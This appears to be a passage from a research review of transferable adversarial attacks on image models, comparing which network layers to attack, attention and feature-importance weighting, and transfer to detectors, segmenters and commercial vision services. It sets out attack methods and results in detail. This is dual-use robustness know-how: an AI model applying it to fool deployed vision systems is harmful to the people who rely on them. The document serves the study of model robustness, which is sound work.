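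One way to use this relationship is to attack the top of the public network. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) argues that each output of the fine-tuned network may be roughly a weighted sum of the original network's outputs, so a perturbation that disrupts the original outputs would probably disrupt the new ones.

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, attack the bottom instead. They look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image, and maximise

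average over ImageNet images of ‖F_k(x + δ)‖²

where F_k(x + δ) is the activations of layer k. This makes the layer as active as possible, whatever the picture. The budget is 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255.

They divided each of three encoders into five parts and attacked each part separately. Two encoders were residual networks trained with SimCLRv2, which teaches a network to recognise different versions of one image as the same. The other was a vision transformer trained with MAE, which teaches a network to fill in missing patches. On ten fine-tuned classification tasks, attacking lower parts worked better. On ImageNet, without fine-tuning, attacking the middle parts worked best.

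In that second result, the last layers were not the best ones to attack on ImageNet, even though a universal perturbation, like a generator, has to work on many images. So having to work on many images can't be enough to make deep layers the best choice, although the encoders and the objective also differ from Zhang and colleagues'.

Ban and Dong argue that a disturbance in the low layers survives because fine-tuning changes those layers least. As support, they measure the overall size of the change in each layer's weights during fine-tuning and find that it grows with depth. For residual networks this measure could be misleading, because later layers have more weights. In a standard ResNet-50, a 3-by-3 layer in the last group has 64 times as many weights as one in the first group, so if every weight changed by the same typical amount, the overall change would still be eight times as large.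 The paper rescales its curves to run from 0 to 1 but describes no correction for layer size. The result for the transformer encoder is more convincing because its blocks are all the same size.

The attack on the first layer gave classifiers built on the transformer an average error rate of 94.0%, compared with 77.7% for the best earlier attack. The difference was smaller on the two residual networks, with error rates of 66.9% versus 59.3% for ResNet-101 and about 71% versus 69% for ResNet-50. These rates include images the classifiers would have misclassified without an attack.

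### The best depth depends on how the encoder learned

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested three vision transformers of the same size and found that the first layer was not the best choice for every encoder, so resistance to fine-tuning is not all that matters. One encoder was trained with MAE and another with DINO, which also uses no labels but encourages the network to group similar images together. The third, AugReg, was trained on ImageNet's category labels.

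Their attack creates a separate perturbation for each image, with a budget of 10. A transformer layer represents an image as a list of tokens, mostly one for each patch, and the attack lowers the average cosine similarity between corresponding tokens of the original and altered images. For a transformer with 12 layers it works as follows:

1. Attack layer 1 for three steps. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, keep the altered image.
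2. Otherwise, return to the original image and attack layers 4 to 12 together.
3. Rank those layers by similarity and select the four with the lowest values.
4. Start once more from the original image and attack only those four layers.

The researchers choose layers by similarity because, in their tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned classifiers made more errors when the similarity was lower. The attacker can therefore choose layers using only the public encoder.

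The table compares this attack with two others. Ban and Dong's attack adds one universal perturbation designed for the lowest layers. An older method, NRDM, maximises the feature distance for each image separately, here at layer 8. The figures are error rates averaged over ten datasets, and the rates without an attack are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| How the encoder learned | No attack | Ban and Dong (low layers) | NRDM (layer 8) | Zheng and colleagues (chosen layers) |
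|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17.6% | 94.7% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| DINO | 11.7% | 23.0% | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| AugReg | 13.4% | 34.4% | 93.6% | 96.4% |

The low-layer attack was very effective against classifiers built on the MAE encoder and weak against the other two. The two older attacks differ in more than depth, but another experiment varied the layer within one method. Attacking a shallow layer worked best for MAE, while attacking the middle layers worked best for DINO and AugReg. In a separate comparison of loss functions, Zheng and colleagues attacked layer 1 for MAE and layer 8 for DINO and AugReg. They chose these layers in advance, so they may not be the exact best ones.

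The similarity measure does not always identify the most effective layers to attack. On CIFAR-10 images, it was lowest at layers 1 to 3 for MAE and 7 to 9 for DINO, which fits the error rates. For AugReg, it was lowest at layers 11 and 12, but attacks on the middle layers caused more errors across the ten datasets. Selecting four layers instead of one may make the method less sensitive to such mistakes.

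Zheng and colleagues conjecture that MAE's shallow features are especially important because its deeper layers gradually reconstruct the picture from them, while the deeper layers of DINO and AugReg mainly group images. They also suggest that older, supervised encoders are vulnerable in the middle and deep layers, and newer, self-supervised ones in the shallow layers. Their own DINO result doesn't fit this pattern, because DINO is self-supervised but was most vulnerable in its middle layers.

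The attack seems to work only if it can change the layer a great deal within the pixel budget and the change survives fine-tuning. Changes to low layers may survive fine-tuning in all three encoders, but only MAE's low layers were easy to disturb.

Comparing fine-tuning methods gives good evidence for the second condition. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the encoder's weights, while LoRA and AdaptFormer freeze them and train small additions. Under Ban and Dong's attack on the DINO encoder, classifiers had an average error rate of 23.0% after full fine-tuning, 48.7% after LoRA and 56.7% after AdaptFormer. Without an attack, the rates differed much less (11.7%, 13.1% and 15.3%), so the attack itself was more effective when the encoder's weights stayed fixed.

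Zheng and colleagues also recorded activations inside the fine-tuned classifiers. At layer 8, the classifier and its encoder had more similar activations for altered images than for originals. This suggests, more directly than an error rate does, that the perturbation has much the same effect in both networks. But the two networks have a common origin, so the result is only weak evidence about targets trained independently.

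All these attacks aim only to make the classifier give a wrong answer, whichever one it is. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal. It builds an attack on a public encoder and counts it as successful only if the secret classifier gives the label the attacker expects. The best depth for causing errors may not be the best for this goal, since early layers did poorly in targeted attacks between ImageNet networks.

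### From classification to detection and segmentation

The target may also perform a different task. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel. An attack on the substitute classifier's category scores has no obvious equivalent for either, but classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks all compute features from the image first.

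In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) alter an image to minimise the standard deviation of all the activations in one layer. They compare this to lowering a photograph's contrast until the objects disappear. Suppose a layer has two activations, (6, 2), and the network uses the first as its score for "dog" and the second as its score for "cat". The network classifies the image as a dog. If the attack changes the activations to (4, 4), the scores are tied.

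More generally, suppose a later score is a weighted sum of the activations a, with weights w. A small step that reduces the standard deviation changes the score in proportion to

−covariance(w, a) / standard deviation(a)

A score is usually high because large weights coincide with large activations. This makes their covariance positive, so the step lowers the score. The same applies to any detector of a useful feature, whatever the task. But a lower score for the right answer doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the competing scores may also fall.

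To find the best layer, Lu and colleagues attacked the convolutional layers of VGG-16 one at a time, with a budget of 16, and tested the images on two detectors and two segmentation networks. Attacks on middle layers did more damage than attacks on the bottom or top. Lu's team chose the seventh of the thirteen convolutional layers, just before the pooling output that Zhang and colleagues used. In ResNet-152, both teams chose the end of the second group of blocks. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Lu and colleagues, recommends the same two layers after tests on classifiers and detectors.

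The middle layers also showed the largest fall in standard deviation, and Lu and colleagues suggest using the size of this fall to choose a layer without access to the target. They think the pixel budget limits the fall in early layers, while late layers have little variation left to remove. But the size of the fall isn't a safe guide on its own. In a network such as VGG-16, multiplying one layer's activations by ten makes its fall ten times as large, and dividing the next layer's weights by ten then leaves every prediction unchanged.

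The main test used three substitutes, five detectors and two segmentation networks. The detectors' mean average precision, which is 100 when every box and label is right, averaged 12.8 after dispersion reduction, compared with a reported 16.7 after TI-DIM, the best of the output attacks. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the 16.7 combines runs of 20 and 100 steps, while dispersion reduction always had 100. TI-DIM's 100-step runs alone average 14.7, which halves the gap.

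Longer runs also helped output attacks more than classification results would suggest, since extra steps often cause overfitting there. With VGG-16 as the substitute, changing a basic output attack from 20 steps to 100 larger ones lowered one detector's score from 9.7 to 4.9. Lu and colleagues found no overfitting across tasks even at 500 steps. An output attack can evidently damage features that detectors share, even though its loss involves only the substitute's categories.

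Lu and colleagues then tried four commercial services from Google, counting each service's answers on the original images as correct. Images made with VGG-16 reduced the accuracy of image labels to 23% and of explicit-content detection to 35%, and the text service read 4.1% of words correctly. The best output attack using VGG-16 left these figures at 39%, 57% and 15.9%. Each figure comes from about 100 images, and the services are the 2019 versions. They didn't vary the layer in this test.

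A suitable layer doesn't guarantee transfer. When Zhang and colleagues used dispersion reduction on ResNet-152 to craft attacks with a budget of 10, the fine-grained classifiers still averaged 83.25% accuracy, compared with 47.08% when attacked with their own generator. They don't state which layer they used for dispersion reduction, so the gap could come from the layer as well as the method.

When a detector is fine-tuned from a known encoder, the best layer to attack seems to depend on the encoder. Zheng and colleagues attacked a detector built on the MAE transformer, which scored 51.5 on unaltered images. NRDM, at layer 8, lowered the score to 45.8, Ban and Dong's low-layer attack lowered it to 35.7, and Zheng and colleagues' own attack lowered it to 35.6. They also found that the low-layer attack did more damage than NRDM to a segmentation network and to classifiers built on MAE. For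 VGG-16, by contrast, attacking the middle layers worked best.

### Best reported depth by setting

The rows come from different networks, objectives and budgets, so differences between them can't be put down to the setting alone.

| Setting | Study | Best reported depth | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same categories, perturbation made for each image | Huang and colleagues; Inkawhich and colleagues | Often three-quarters of the way up residual networks; earlier in Inception designs | Fairly strong that the best layer precedes the output; exact depth varies with network and goal |
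| Same categories, generator | Zhang and colleagues | Last block of ResNet-152 | Weak: the average may include the substitute |
| Other categories, coarse-grained | Zhang and colleagues | After 3 of 50 blocks in ResNet-152 | Moderate: four datasets, but most have tiny images |
| Other categories, fine-grained | Zhang and colleagues | After 11 of 50 blocks in ResNet-152 | Moderate: nine targets, possibly related to ImageNet networks |
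| Fine-tuned from a known encoder, universal perturbation | Ban and Dong | Lowest of five parts | Fairly strong for the three encoders tested, over ten datasets |
| Fine-tuned from a known transformer, perturbation made for each image | Zheng and colleagues | Shallow for MAE; middle for DINO and AugReg | Fairly strong that depth varies by encoder; cause untested |
| Detection and segmentation, no known shared encoder | Lu and colleagues | Middle of VGG-16 | Moderate: four targets, one objective |
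| Detection and segmentation, fine-tuned from MAE | Zheng and colleagues | Probably shallow | Weak: the attacks differ in more than depth |

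## How do biased feature maps weaken an attack?

A well-chosen layer still contains feature maps that respond in different places, and an attack on the whole layer disturbs all of them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some of these maps weakened their attack. Their evidence is the pair of VGG-16 maps for one bird photograph, where only one map captures the bird.

The two maps illustrate the problem, but they are too few to show how common it is. Zhang and colleagues don't count how many of the layer's 256 maps miss the bird or name a category that the second map's channel prefers. Class selectivity might explain the miss, but that is an inference. ImageNet also has dozens of bird categories, so the network's training images included many birds.

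Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, had already seen something similar in the output of VGG-16's last pooling layer. They laid randomly chosen maps over photographs and found that some were active on a head or a tail and others on background. Channel 464 was active on one bird's tail and on another bird's head. Channel 274 was active on a German shepherd's head, but only on part of the background in a photograph of a cockapoo. Because the same channel can respond to the object in one image and miss it in another, an attacker can't identify "biased channels" from a single picture.

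The bird photograph in the illustration comes from CUB-200-2011, but the attack uses VGG-16 only during the generator's training on ImageNet. Biased maps can therefore weaken the attack only by misdirecting that training.

The training objective makes this plausible. The generator learns to lower the cosine similarity between a layer's original and altered activations, and an activation on leaves counts as much as an equally large one on a bird. Each pixel has its own perturbation budget, so disturbing the leaves doesn't reduce the budget for the bird. But the generator uses the same weights for all images, so if it can lower the similarity by disturbing backgrounds, it may learn patterns that work better on backgrounds than on objects.

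### Averaging the maps into one set of weights

The correction that Zhang and colleagues propose borrows an idea from ensembles, in which several models vote and their separate errors partly cancel. Here the maps take the place of the models. At each position, the method adds up the activations of all C channels and divides by C:

A = |sum over channels of F_c(x)| / C

The result is a single map, which they call domain-agnostic attention. The method multiplies every channel by A, position by position, and trains the generator to minimise

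cos(A ⊙ F(x′), A ⊙ F(x))

where ⊙ stands for this multiplication. The original image supplies A for both sides. Dividing by C makes no difference to the objective, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale.

Suppose a layer has three channels with 2-by-2 maps. The bird is at the top left and there are leaves at the bottom right.

| | Top left (bird) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right (leaves) |
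|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average, A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 1 × A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 × A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 3 × A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Without the weights, a perturbation that erased only the response to the leaves would lower the cosine from 1 to 0.82, and one that erased only the responses to the bird would lower it to 0.58. With the weights, the first would lower it to 0.94 and the second to 0.33. The weights therefore make disturbing the leaves less useful to the generator and disturbing the bird more useful.

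The correction weights positions, so it does not change the balance between channels at any position and cannot turn down channel 3 as a whole. If channel 3 also responded faintly to the bird, the correction would double that response along with those of channels 1 and 2.

One very active channel can also reverse the effect. If channel 3 has an activation of 12 on the leaves instead of 3, the average is 4 there and still 2 on the bird. Erasing the leaves would then lower the cosine to 0.33 without the weights and 0.17 with them, while erasing the bird would lower it to 0.94 without them and 0.98 with them, so the correction directs the generator towards the leaves. The correction helps only if the channels' combined activation is higher on the object than elsewhere.

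Negative activations can cause a different problem by cancelling positive ones when averaged. A ReLU has already removed them at the attacked layers of the VGG and residual networks, but in DenseNet-169's standard design, the output of a dense block comes straight from convolutions and can be negative. Activations of 5 and −5 at one position average to 0, so that position gets no weight despite two strong responses. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) avoids this cancellation by summing absolute values, and uses the resulting maps to train small networks to be active in the same places as larger ones.

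### Does the average find the object?

Wei and colleagues tested the sum of the maps as an object detector, using a VGG-16 trained only on ImageNet:

1. Add up the 512 maps at the last pooling output.
2. Mark every position where the sum is above its mean for that image.
3. Keep only the largest connected region.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains it.

They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box (intersection over union) was above 0.5. They also repeated the test without step 3.

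| Photographs | Correct boxes, largest region only | Correct boxes, all marked regions |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.79% | 45.18% |
| Dogs | 78.86% | 68.67% |
| Aircraft | 94.91% | 59.83% |
| Cars | 90.96% | 79.36% |

The sum of the maps usually locates the object, even though many single maps don't. The attack has no step that removes stray regions, so the last column is closer to what the attack uses. But a box exaggerates the harm, because one stray spot in a corner can stretch it across the whole picture. In a weight map, the same spot affects only its own position. The car result is also less impressive than it looks, because an earlier method without a deep network got 93.05%.

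Photographs with several objects are harder for this method. *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming* (2017) shows a photograph of a bicycle in which the summed map also marks a person and a signboard. In a photograph from the "dining table" category, it marks a person instead of the table. The sum shows where the network responds strongly, which need not be where the target's category is. Fine-grained datasets suit the method because their photographs usually have one main object.

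### What the correction achieves

The table gives the targets' average accuracy after attacks with a perturbation budget of 10. The coarse-grained averages are calculated from the results for each substitute.

| Targets | Substitutes averaged | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 4 | 46.52% | 36.42% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 18.45% | 13.47% |
| Coarse-grained | 4 | 62.80% | 62.97% |

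On the fine-grained datasets, the correction strengthened the attack in 33 of the 36 combinations of substitute and target. The average gain ranged from 5.5 percentage points with ResNet-152 to 16.0 with VGG-19. On the coarse-grained datasets, the average barely changed, and the attack became slightly weaker with three of the four substitutes.

The fine-grained gain is too large to be explained by random variation between training runs. Across five VGG-16 generators trained with different random seeds, the correction lowered the accuracy of a SENet-154 bird classifier from 52.55 ± 0.69% to 41.10 ± 0.83%. Zhang and colleagues ran this check for only one substitute model.

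*NAT* (2025), which introduces a different attack, provides an outside check of the uncorrected attack only. It reports an average accuracy of 50.93% for the uncorrected generator on the same fine-grained targets, compared with 51.07% in the original results for VGG-16. All nine individual figures agree to within 0.6 points. New training runs vary more than that, so *NAT* probably reused the published generator. The agreement supports the original measurement but doesn't show that an independent training run would give the same result.

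The ImageNet averages include the substitute itself, but leaving it out still gives a drop from 20.9% to 15.4%. The substitute and the targets have the same categories here, so the correction is useful even when the target's categories aren't new. This makes sense if the problem arises during training, because a channel tuned to dog fur will also miss the object in most ImageNet photographs, which don't show dogs.

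The correction also does more than reduce overfitting to one substitute. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the generator trained against all four substitutes, the bird classifier's accuracy fell from 29.15% to 18.47%. The correction helped in attacks on classifiers of other objects too. With the generator trained on bird photographs, it lowered the accuracy of car models from 68.25% to 54.65%, even though the weights were calculated only from pictures of birds.

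It is less clear that the generator learned to focus on objects. Zhang and colleagues averaged the channels in the first part of the corrected and uncorrected generators for a photograph of a Boeing 747, and marked every position where the corrected generator's average was higher. The marked area lay mostly on the aircraft. But this is one photograph, and the method marks tiny and large differences the same way.

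*FACL-Attack* (2024) presents similar difference maps for several datasets. Its method alters the frequency components of training images and separates or aligns their features. Its generator also focuses more on the object than the baseline does, and *FACL-Attack* suggests that this focus could explain why its attacks transfer better. Object focus and stronger attacks occur together in both studies, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

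The published comparison tests the attack only with and without the averaged map A, so it can't separate the benefit of finding the object from the benefit of emphasising highly active positions. A more convincing test would also replace A with other weights. Hand-drawn object outlines would show how much a perfect focus on the object can achieve. Weights that favour the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put the object, would show whether the network's activations are needed at all.

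### Coarse-grained targets and random normalisation

The coarse-grained average changed little because, with all four substitutes, the correction made the attack slightly stronger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but weaker on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In the five-seed check, the correction raised the SVHN network's accuracy after attack from 90.25 ± 0.29% to 91.86 ± 0.37%, which is more than the variation between runs.

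Zhang and colleagues also tried a second change, random normalisation, which made the attack stronger on coarse-grained targets. Datasets differ in brightness and contrast, and pixel values in ImageNet vary about twice as much as those in SVHN. To imitate other datasets, they transform each training image before it enters the substitute:

RN(x) = σ × (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The constants μ and σ are the usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation, while μ′ and σ′ are drawn at random, with μ′ centred on 0.50 and σ′ on 0.75. If σ is 0.225 and σ′ is 0.75, the transformation reduces contrast to 0.225 / 0.75, or 30% of the original, so two pixels that differed by 0.4 now differ by 0.12. Both the original and altered images go through this step, so the generator has to disturb features under varying conditions, mostly at low contrast.

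Random normalisation lowered average accuracy after attack from 62.80% to 60.12% on the coarse-grained targets, from 46.52% to 39.33% on the fine-grained ones and from 18.45% to 12.62% on ImageNet. Ordinary augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) was less effective. With VGG-19 as the substitute, it weakened the attack on fine-grained targets, raising their accuracy from 58.71% to 62.29%, while random normalisation lowered it to 47.78%. But Zhang and colleagues chose the centres of the random draws after comparing results on the target datasets, which an attacker without access to the targets couldn't do.

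They offer two reasons why random normalisation works better than averaging on coarse-grained targets and worse on fine-grained ones. One is that varying the normalisation during training brings the substitute closer to the coarse-grained networks, which scale their inputs differently. This can't be the main reason the method works, because the fine-grained networks use ImageNet's values and the gain was larger on them (7.2 points) than on the coarse-grained networks (2.7 points).

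The other reason is resolution. Smaller images have coarser intermediate features, and an average over maps can't separate an object from its background if one activation covers most of the picture. But the weights apply only during training, on ImageNet photographs of ordinary size, so low resolution could matter only by stopping the generator from applying what it learned there. The benefit also doesn't consistently grow with image size. The correction helped a little on the 32-pixel CIFAR images but, on average, not at all on the 96-pixel STL-10 images.

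The attack may do badly on SVHN for a different reason. ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, so a generator that learns to focus on these may neglect house numbers. One result counts against this explanation. When the generator was trained on bird photographs, the correction improved the attack on SVHN, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 91.67% to 87.28%.

Averaging and random normalisation sometimes interfere with each other. They worked well together with ResNet-152 as the substitute, lowering accuracy on fine-grained targets to 35.75%, compared with 41.60% for averaging alone and 38.67% for random normalisation alone. The combination was less effective with DenseNet-169. Zhang and colleagues compared averaged maps and found that random normalisation strengthened the response to the object in VGG-16 but suppressed it in DenseNet-169. In DenseNet-169, the weights would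 then steer the generator away from the object.

That explanation agrees with the arithmetic of the correction, which fails when the object doesn't have the highest average. But the evidence is again a few pictures, and the explanation works only if the experiments calculated A after random normalisation, whereas the paper's formula calculates it from the image before normalisation. Cancellation between positive and negative activations might also make DenseNet-169 behave differently, but nobody has tested this.

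### Weights from a transformer's attention

A more recent attack allows a comparison with and without position weights. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) train a generator against the vision transformers DINO and MAE, separately or together. Their objective has the same form as the one above, but the weights come from the transformer's attention. Each patch's weight is its share of the class token's attention, averaged over the layer's attention heads.

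The table shows the percentage of altered images that fooled the target, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. The figures are averages over nine fine-grained and four coarse-grained targets. In the versions with a fine grid, the patches overlap, which gives the transformer more positions.

| Substitute | Grid | Fine-grained, no weights | Fine-grained, weights | Coarse-grained, no weights | Coarse-grained, weights |
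|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Standard | 57.4 | 51.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| DINO | Fine | 61.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 22.3 |
| MAE | Standard | 39.7 | 51.8 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| MAE | Fine | 39.8 | 43.1 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Both | Standard | 70.2 | 69.8 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Both | Fine | 57.5 | 68.0 | 25.9 | 23.6 |

Like the averaged maps, the weights barely help on coarse-grained targets. On fine-grained targets they help in three versions, hurt in two and make little difference in one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the weights help in most cases, which is a generous reading of these averages. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is noise.

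The DINO results count against the idea that finding the object is enough. DINO's attention is known to pick out foreground objects, yet weighting by it weakened the attack on fine-grained targets with both grids. On ImageNet targets, attention weighting consistently helped when the substitute was DINO or MAE alone, but weakened the attack when the substitute was a transformer trained on category labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the weakening to the supervised network's noisier attention maps.

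### Object capture and the choice of layer

How well an average isolates the object probably depends on the layer's depth. In summed maps from many networks, Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that early layers were most active at sharp changes in brightness, middle layers on distinctive parts such as eyes or wheels, and top layers on whole objects. They judged this by eye and didn't measure it.

This suggests that averaging can't do much in a shallow layer. The edge of a leaf activates an edge detector as strongly as the edge of a wing does, so the average marks outlines throughout the picture. *Spatial Attention Improves Iterative 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2021) describes such a case in a DenseNet trained to estimate an object's position and orientation. The network's averaged activations were high along the object's outline, but also in the background. The paper suggests that deeper layers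 might filter out some of the background but lose fine detail.

The same trade-off appears between neighbouring layers near the top of a network. *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming* compares the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 with the one before it. The earlier layer follows the object's boundary more closely but also marks other objects. Keeping only the positions that both layers marked improved localisation by 1.5% on average. Wei and colleagues likewise found that a layer slightly before the last pooling output of VGG-16 outlined a bird more accurately but gave a noisier map.

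Deep layers may have a further weakness that these tests couldn't reveal, because birds, dogs, aircraft and cars all have categories in ImageNet and the channels of the last layers have learned to respond to them. Many of those channels are selective, so an object unlike anything in ImageNet might activate few of them. The average over channels could then be highest on something familiar in the background. If so, deep maps isolate only familiar objects well, and a middle layer is a compromise. It responds more to parts than to bare edges, and parts such as wheels and eyes recur in many new categories.

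This would fit the finding that a middle layer of ResNet-152 transferred best to fine-grained targets. But Zhang and colleagues attribute that finding to low-level features being more similar across datasets, which would produce much the same result. They tested the averaging correction at only one layer of each substitute, so their results can't show whether missed objects make some layers worse than others. Later attacks have often kept their choice of layer. *FACL-Attack* uses the same pooling output of VGG-16, and *AIM* (2025) also uses the middle layers they chose.

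No published study appears to have measured, for each layer, both how well the maps capture the object and how well an attack on that layer transfers. Wu and colleagues come closest. They varied the attacked layer of DINO and MAE and found that transfer to other ImageNet networks tended to improve with depth up to the second-to-last layer, then fell at the last. They also show how the attention maps change with depth, but they don't measure how much attention falls on the object. Their layer test doesn't include targets with other categories.

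The measurement would be simple, because CUB-200-2011 and several other datasets come with a box around each object. For every map, one could divide the share of activation inside the box by the share of the image that the box covers. A map with 60% of its activation in a box covering 20% of the image would score 3, and a map equally active everywhere would score 1. Calculating this score at each layer, for objects inside and outside ImageNet's categories, would show how many maps are biased and whether deep layers fail on unfamiliar objects. Training generators at the same layers, with and without the weights, would show whether the score predicts transfer.

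## Should an attack average, weight or single out channels?

The averaging correction multiplies every channel at one position by the same number. It can favour positions on the bird over positions on the leaves, but it can't favour a channel that helps the network recognise the bird over one that is merely active there. Some attacks do choose among channels. A weighted attack gives each activation its own weight, calculated from the substitute's derivatives. A single-channel attack disturbs one channel and ignores the rest.

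### Weights from masked copies

When an attack targets a whole layer, much of the change it makes may fall on features that only the substitute uses. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) try to avoid this in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* by measuring how much each activation matters to the correct answer. They use the derivative of the correct category's score with respect to the activation. If it is positive, raising the activation would raise the score.

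In their pictures of VGG-16, these derivatives were noisy and often large away from the object. They suspected that much of the noise was peculiar to the substitute. Their attack, FIA, therefore averages the derivatives over damaged copies of the image:

1. Make several copies of the original image and blank out randomly chosen pixels in each.
2. For each copy, calculate the derivative of the correct category's score with respect to every activation at the attacked layer.
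3. Add up the derivatives for each activation and rescale the whole list to length 1. The results are the weights.
4. Alter the image in small clipped steps so as to make the weighted sum of its activations as low as possible.

In symbols, the weights are

W = (1 / C) × sum over copies n of ∂s(x ⊙ M_n) / ∂F

where s is the score, M_n is a mask of zeros and ones, and C does the rescaling. The attack then minimises

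sum over activations of W × F(x′)

Suppose the derivatives for one activation are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 on three copies, and those for another are 2, −2 and 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the attack concentrates on the first activation, even though the second had derivatives of larger magnitude on two of the copies.

The weighted sum rewards different changes than a plain distance does. For example, a layer might have three activations for a photograph of a dog. Fur has a weight of 0.8, grass has 0, and feathers, which count against "dog", have −0.6.

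| Change | Fur, grass, feathers | Distance from the original | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 1 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Remove the grass | 5, 0, 1 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen the fur | 10, 5, 1 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Weaken the fur and add feathers | 2, 5, 5 | 5 | −1.4 |

An attack that maximises distance scores all three changes equally, while FIA scores the last one best, which lowers the evidence for "dog" and raises the evidence against it.

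The next table compares FIA with an output attack that uses momentum and with two unweighted feature-level attacks, NRDM and FDA. NRDM maximises the feature distance. FDA lowers activations that are above the channel average at their position and raises those below it. Each figure is the percentage of altered images that fooled the target, averaged here over the six networks other than the substitute.

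| Substitute | Output attack | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 96.0 |

Like FIA, FDA pushes some activations up and others down, but it decides which by activity alone. It beat NRDM only with VGG-16 as the substitute, so a strong activation evidently isn't a reliable sign that it supports the right answer. FIA's advantage could come from the signs of its weights, their sizes or its use of the correct label, and this table can't show how much each contributes.

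### Weights along a path from a blank image

A derivative can be misleading when the score no longer changes with the activation. Suppose the score for "dog" rises by 1 for each unit of fur activation up to 5, then stays flat. In a photograph with a fur activation of 10, the derivative is 0, even though the fur has added 5 to the score.

Zhang and colleagues designed their neuron attribution attack, NAA, to deal with this saturation. NAA brightens a black image in equal steps until it becomes the original, and averages the derivatives along the way. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the activation of 10 gives the correct contribution, 5.

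The exact contribution of activation j is

A_j = sum over pixels i of x_i × average along the path of (∂s/∂F_j × ∂F_j/∂x_i)

If the black image scores about 0, the contributions of all the activations in a layer add up to the score of the original image. But the calculation needs a separate derivative for every activation, which can mean nearly a million of them at each step of the path. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the two factors in the brackets vary independently along the path, which gives

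A_j ≈ (F_j(x) − F_j(black)) × average along the path of ∂s/∂F_j

The attack calculates the average derivatives once, from the original image, and then alters the image to minimise the sum of the contributions.

Despite its different derivation, NAA in its default form minimises the same kind of weighted sum as FIA, because F_j(black) is a constant and has no effect on how the attack changes the pixels. The images on the path are darker copies of the original, so the main difference is that NAA averages derivatives over darkened copies instead of masked ones.

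The two attacks also perform similarly. Zhang and colleagues used each of four networks in turn as the substitute for attacking the other three. NAA fooled the targets 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for FIA and 63.9% for NRDM. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) reran FIA and NAA on four normally trained targets. Both averaged about 77% with Inception-v3 as the substitute, while FIA led by 95.2% to 92.8% with VGG-16. The objection about saturation is sound in theory, but correcting for it doesn't consistently improve transfer to normally trained networks.

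Zhang and colleagues also tested whether to give evidence against the correct category less weight than evidence for it, and the attack was most effective when both counted equally. They tried exaggerating large contributions with squares and exponentials, and shrinking them with square roots and logarithms, but the unmodified values worked best.

### Better copies, and two newer schemes

Better copies might give better weights if these attacks differ in their choice of copies. Luo and colleagues argue that masking and darkening mainly alter an image's content, while convolutional networks also rely on fine texture and edges. Their attack, SAFER, divides each copy into a 5-by-5 grid and gives each block a 10% chance of being replaced with a block from an image of another category. It then converts the result into frequencies, adds a weaker, rotated version of the same frequencies and converts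 the sum back into an image.

With Inception-v3 as the substitute, SAFER fooled the same four targets 82.5% of the time. RPA, which masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels, averaged 80.0%. Every method averaged derivatives over 30 copies, so the gain over FIA didn't come from using more copies.

SAFER's two changes worked better together than alone. In this separate set of runs, replacing blocks alone gave 64.6%, mixing frequencies alone gave 74.9%, and doing both gave 81.8%. The results with neither change are hard to interpret because they almost match those of the plain output attack, so they don't show what weights from unaltered copies would achieve.

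Two other schemes depart further from FIA. BFA (Blackbox Feature-driven Attack) calculates its weights from the intermediate images of an ordinary iterative attack. It uses these weights to suppress features that seem specific to the substitute and strengthen features that other networks may share. P2FA (Pixel2Feature Attack) disturbs the activations directly, several times, according to their importance, and then looks for pixels that produce the disturbed activations.

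### The 2026 benchmark

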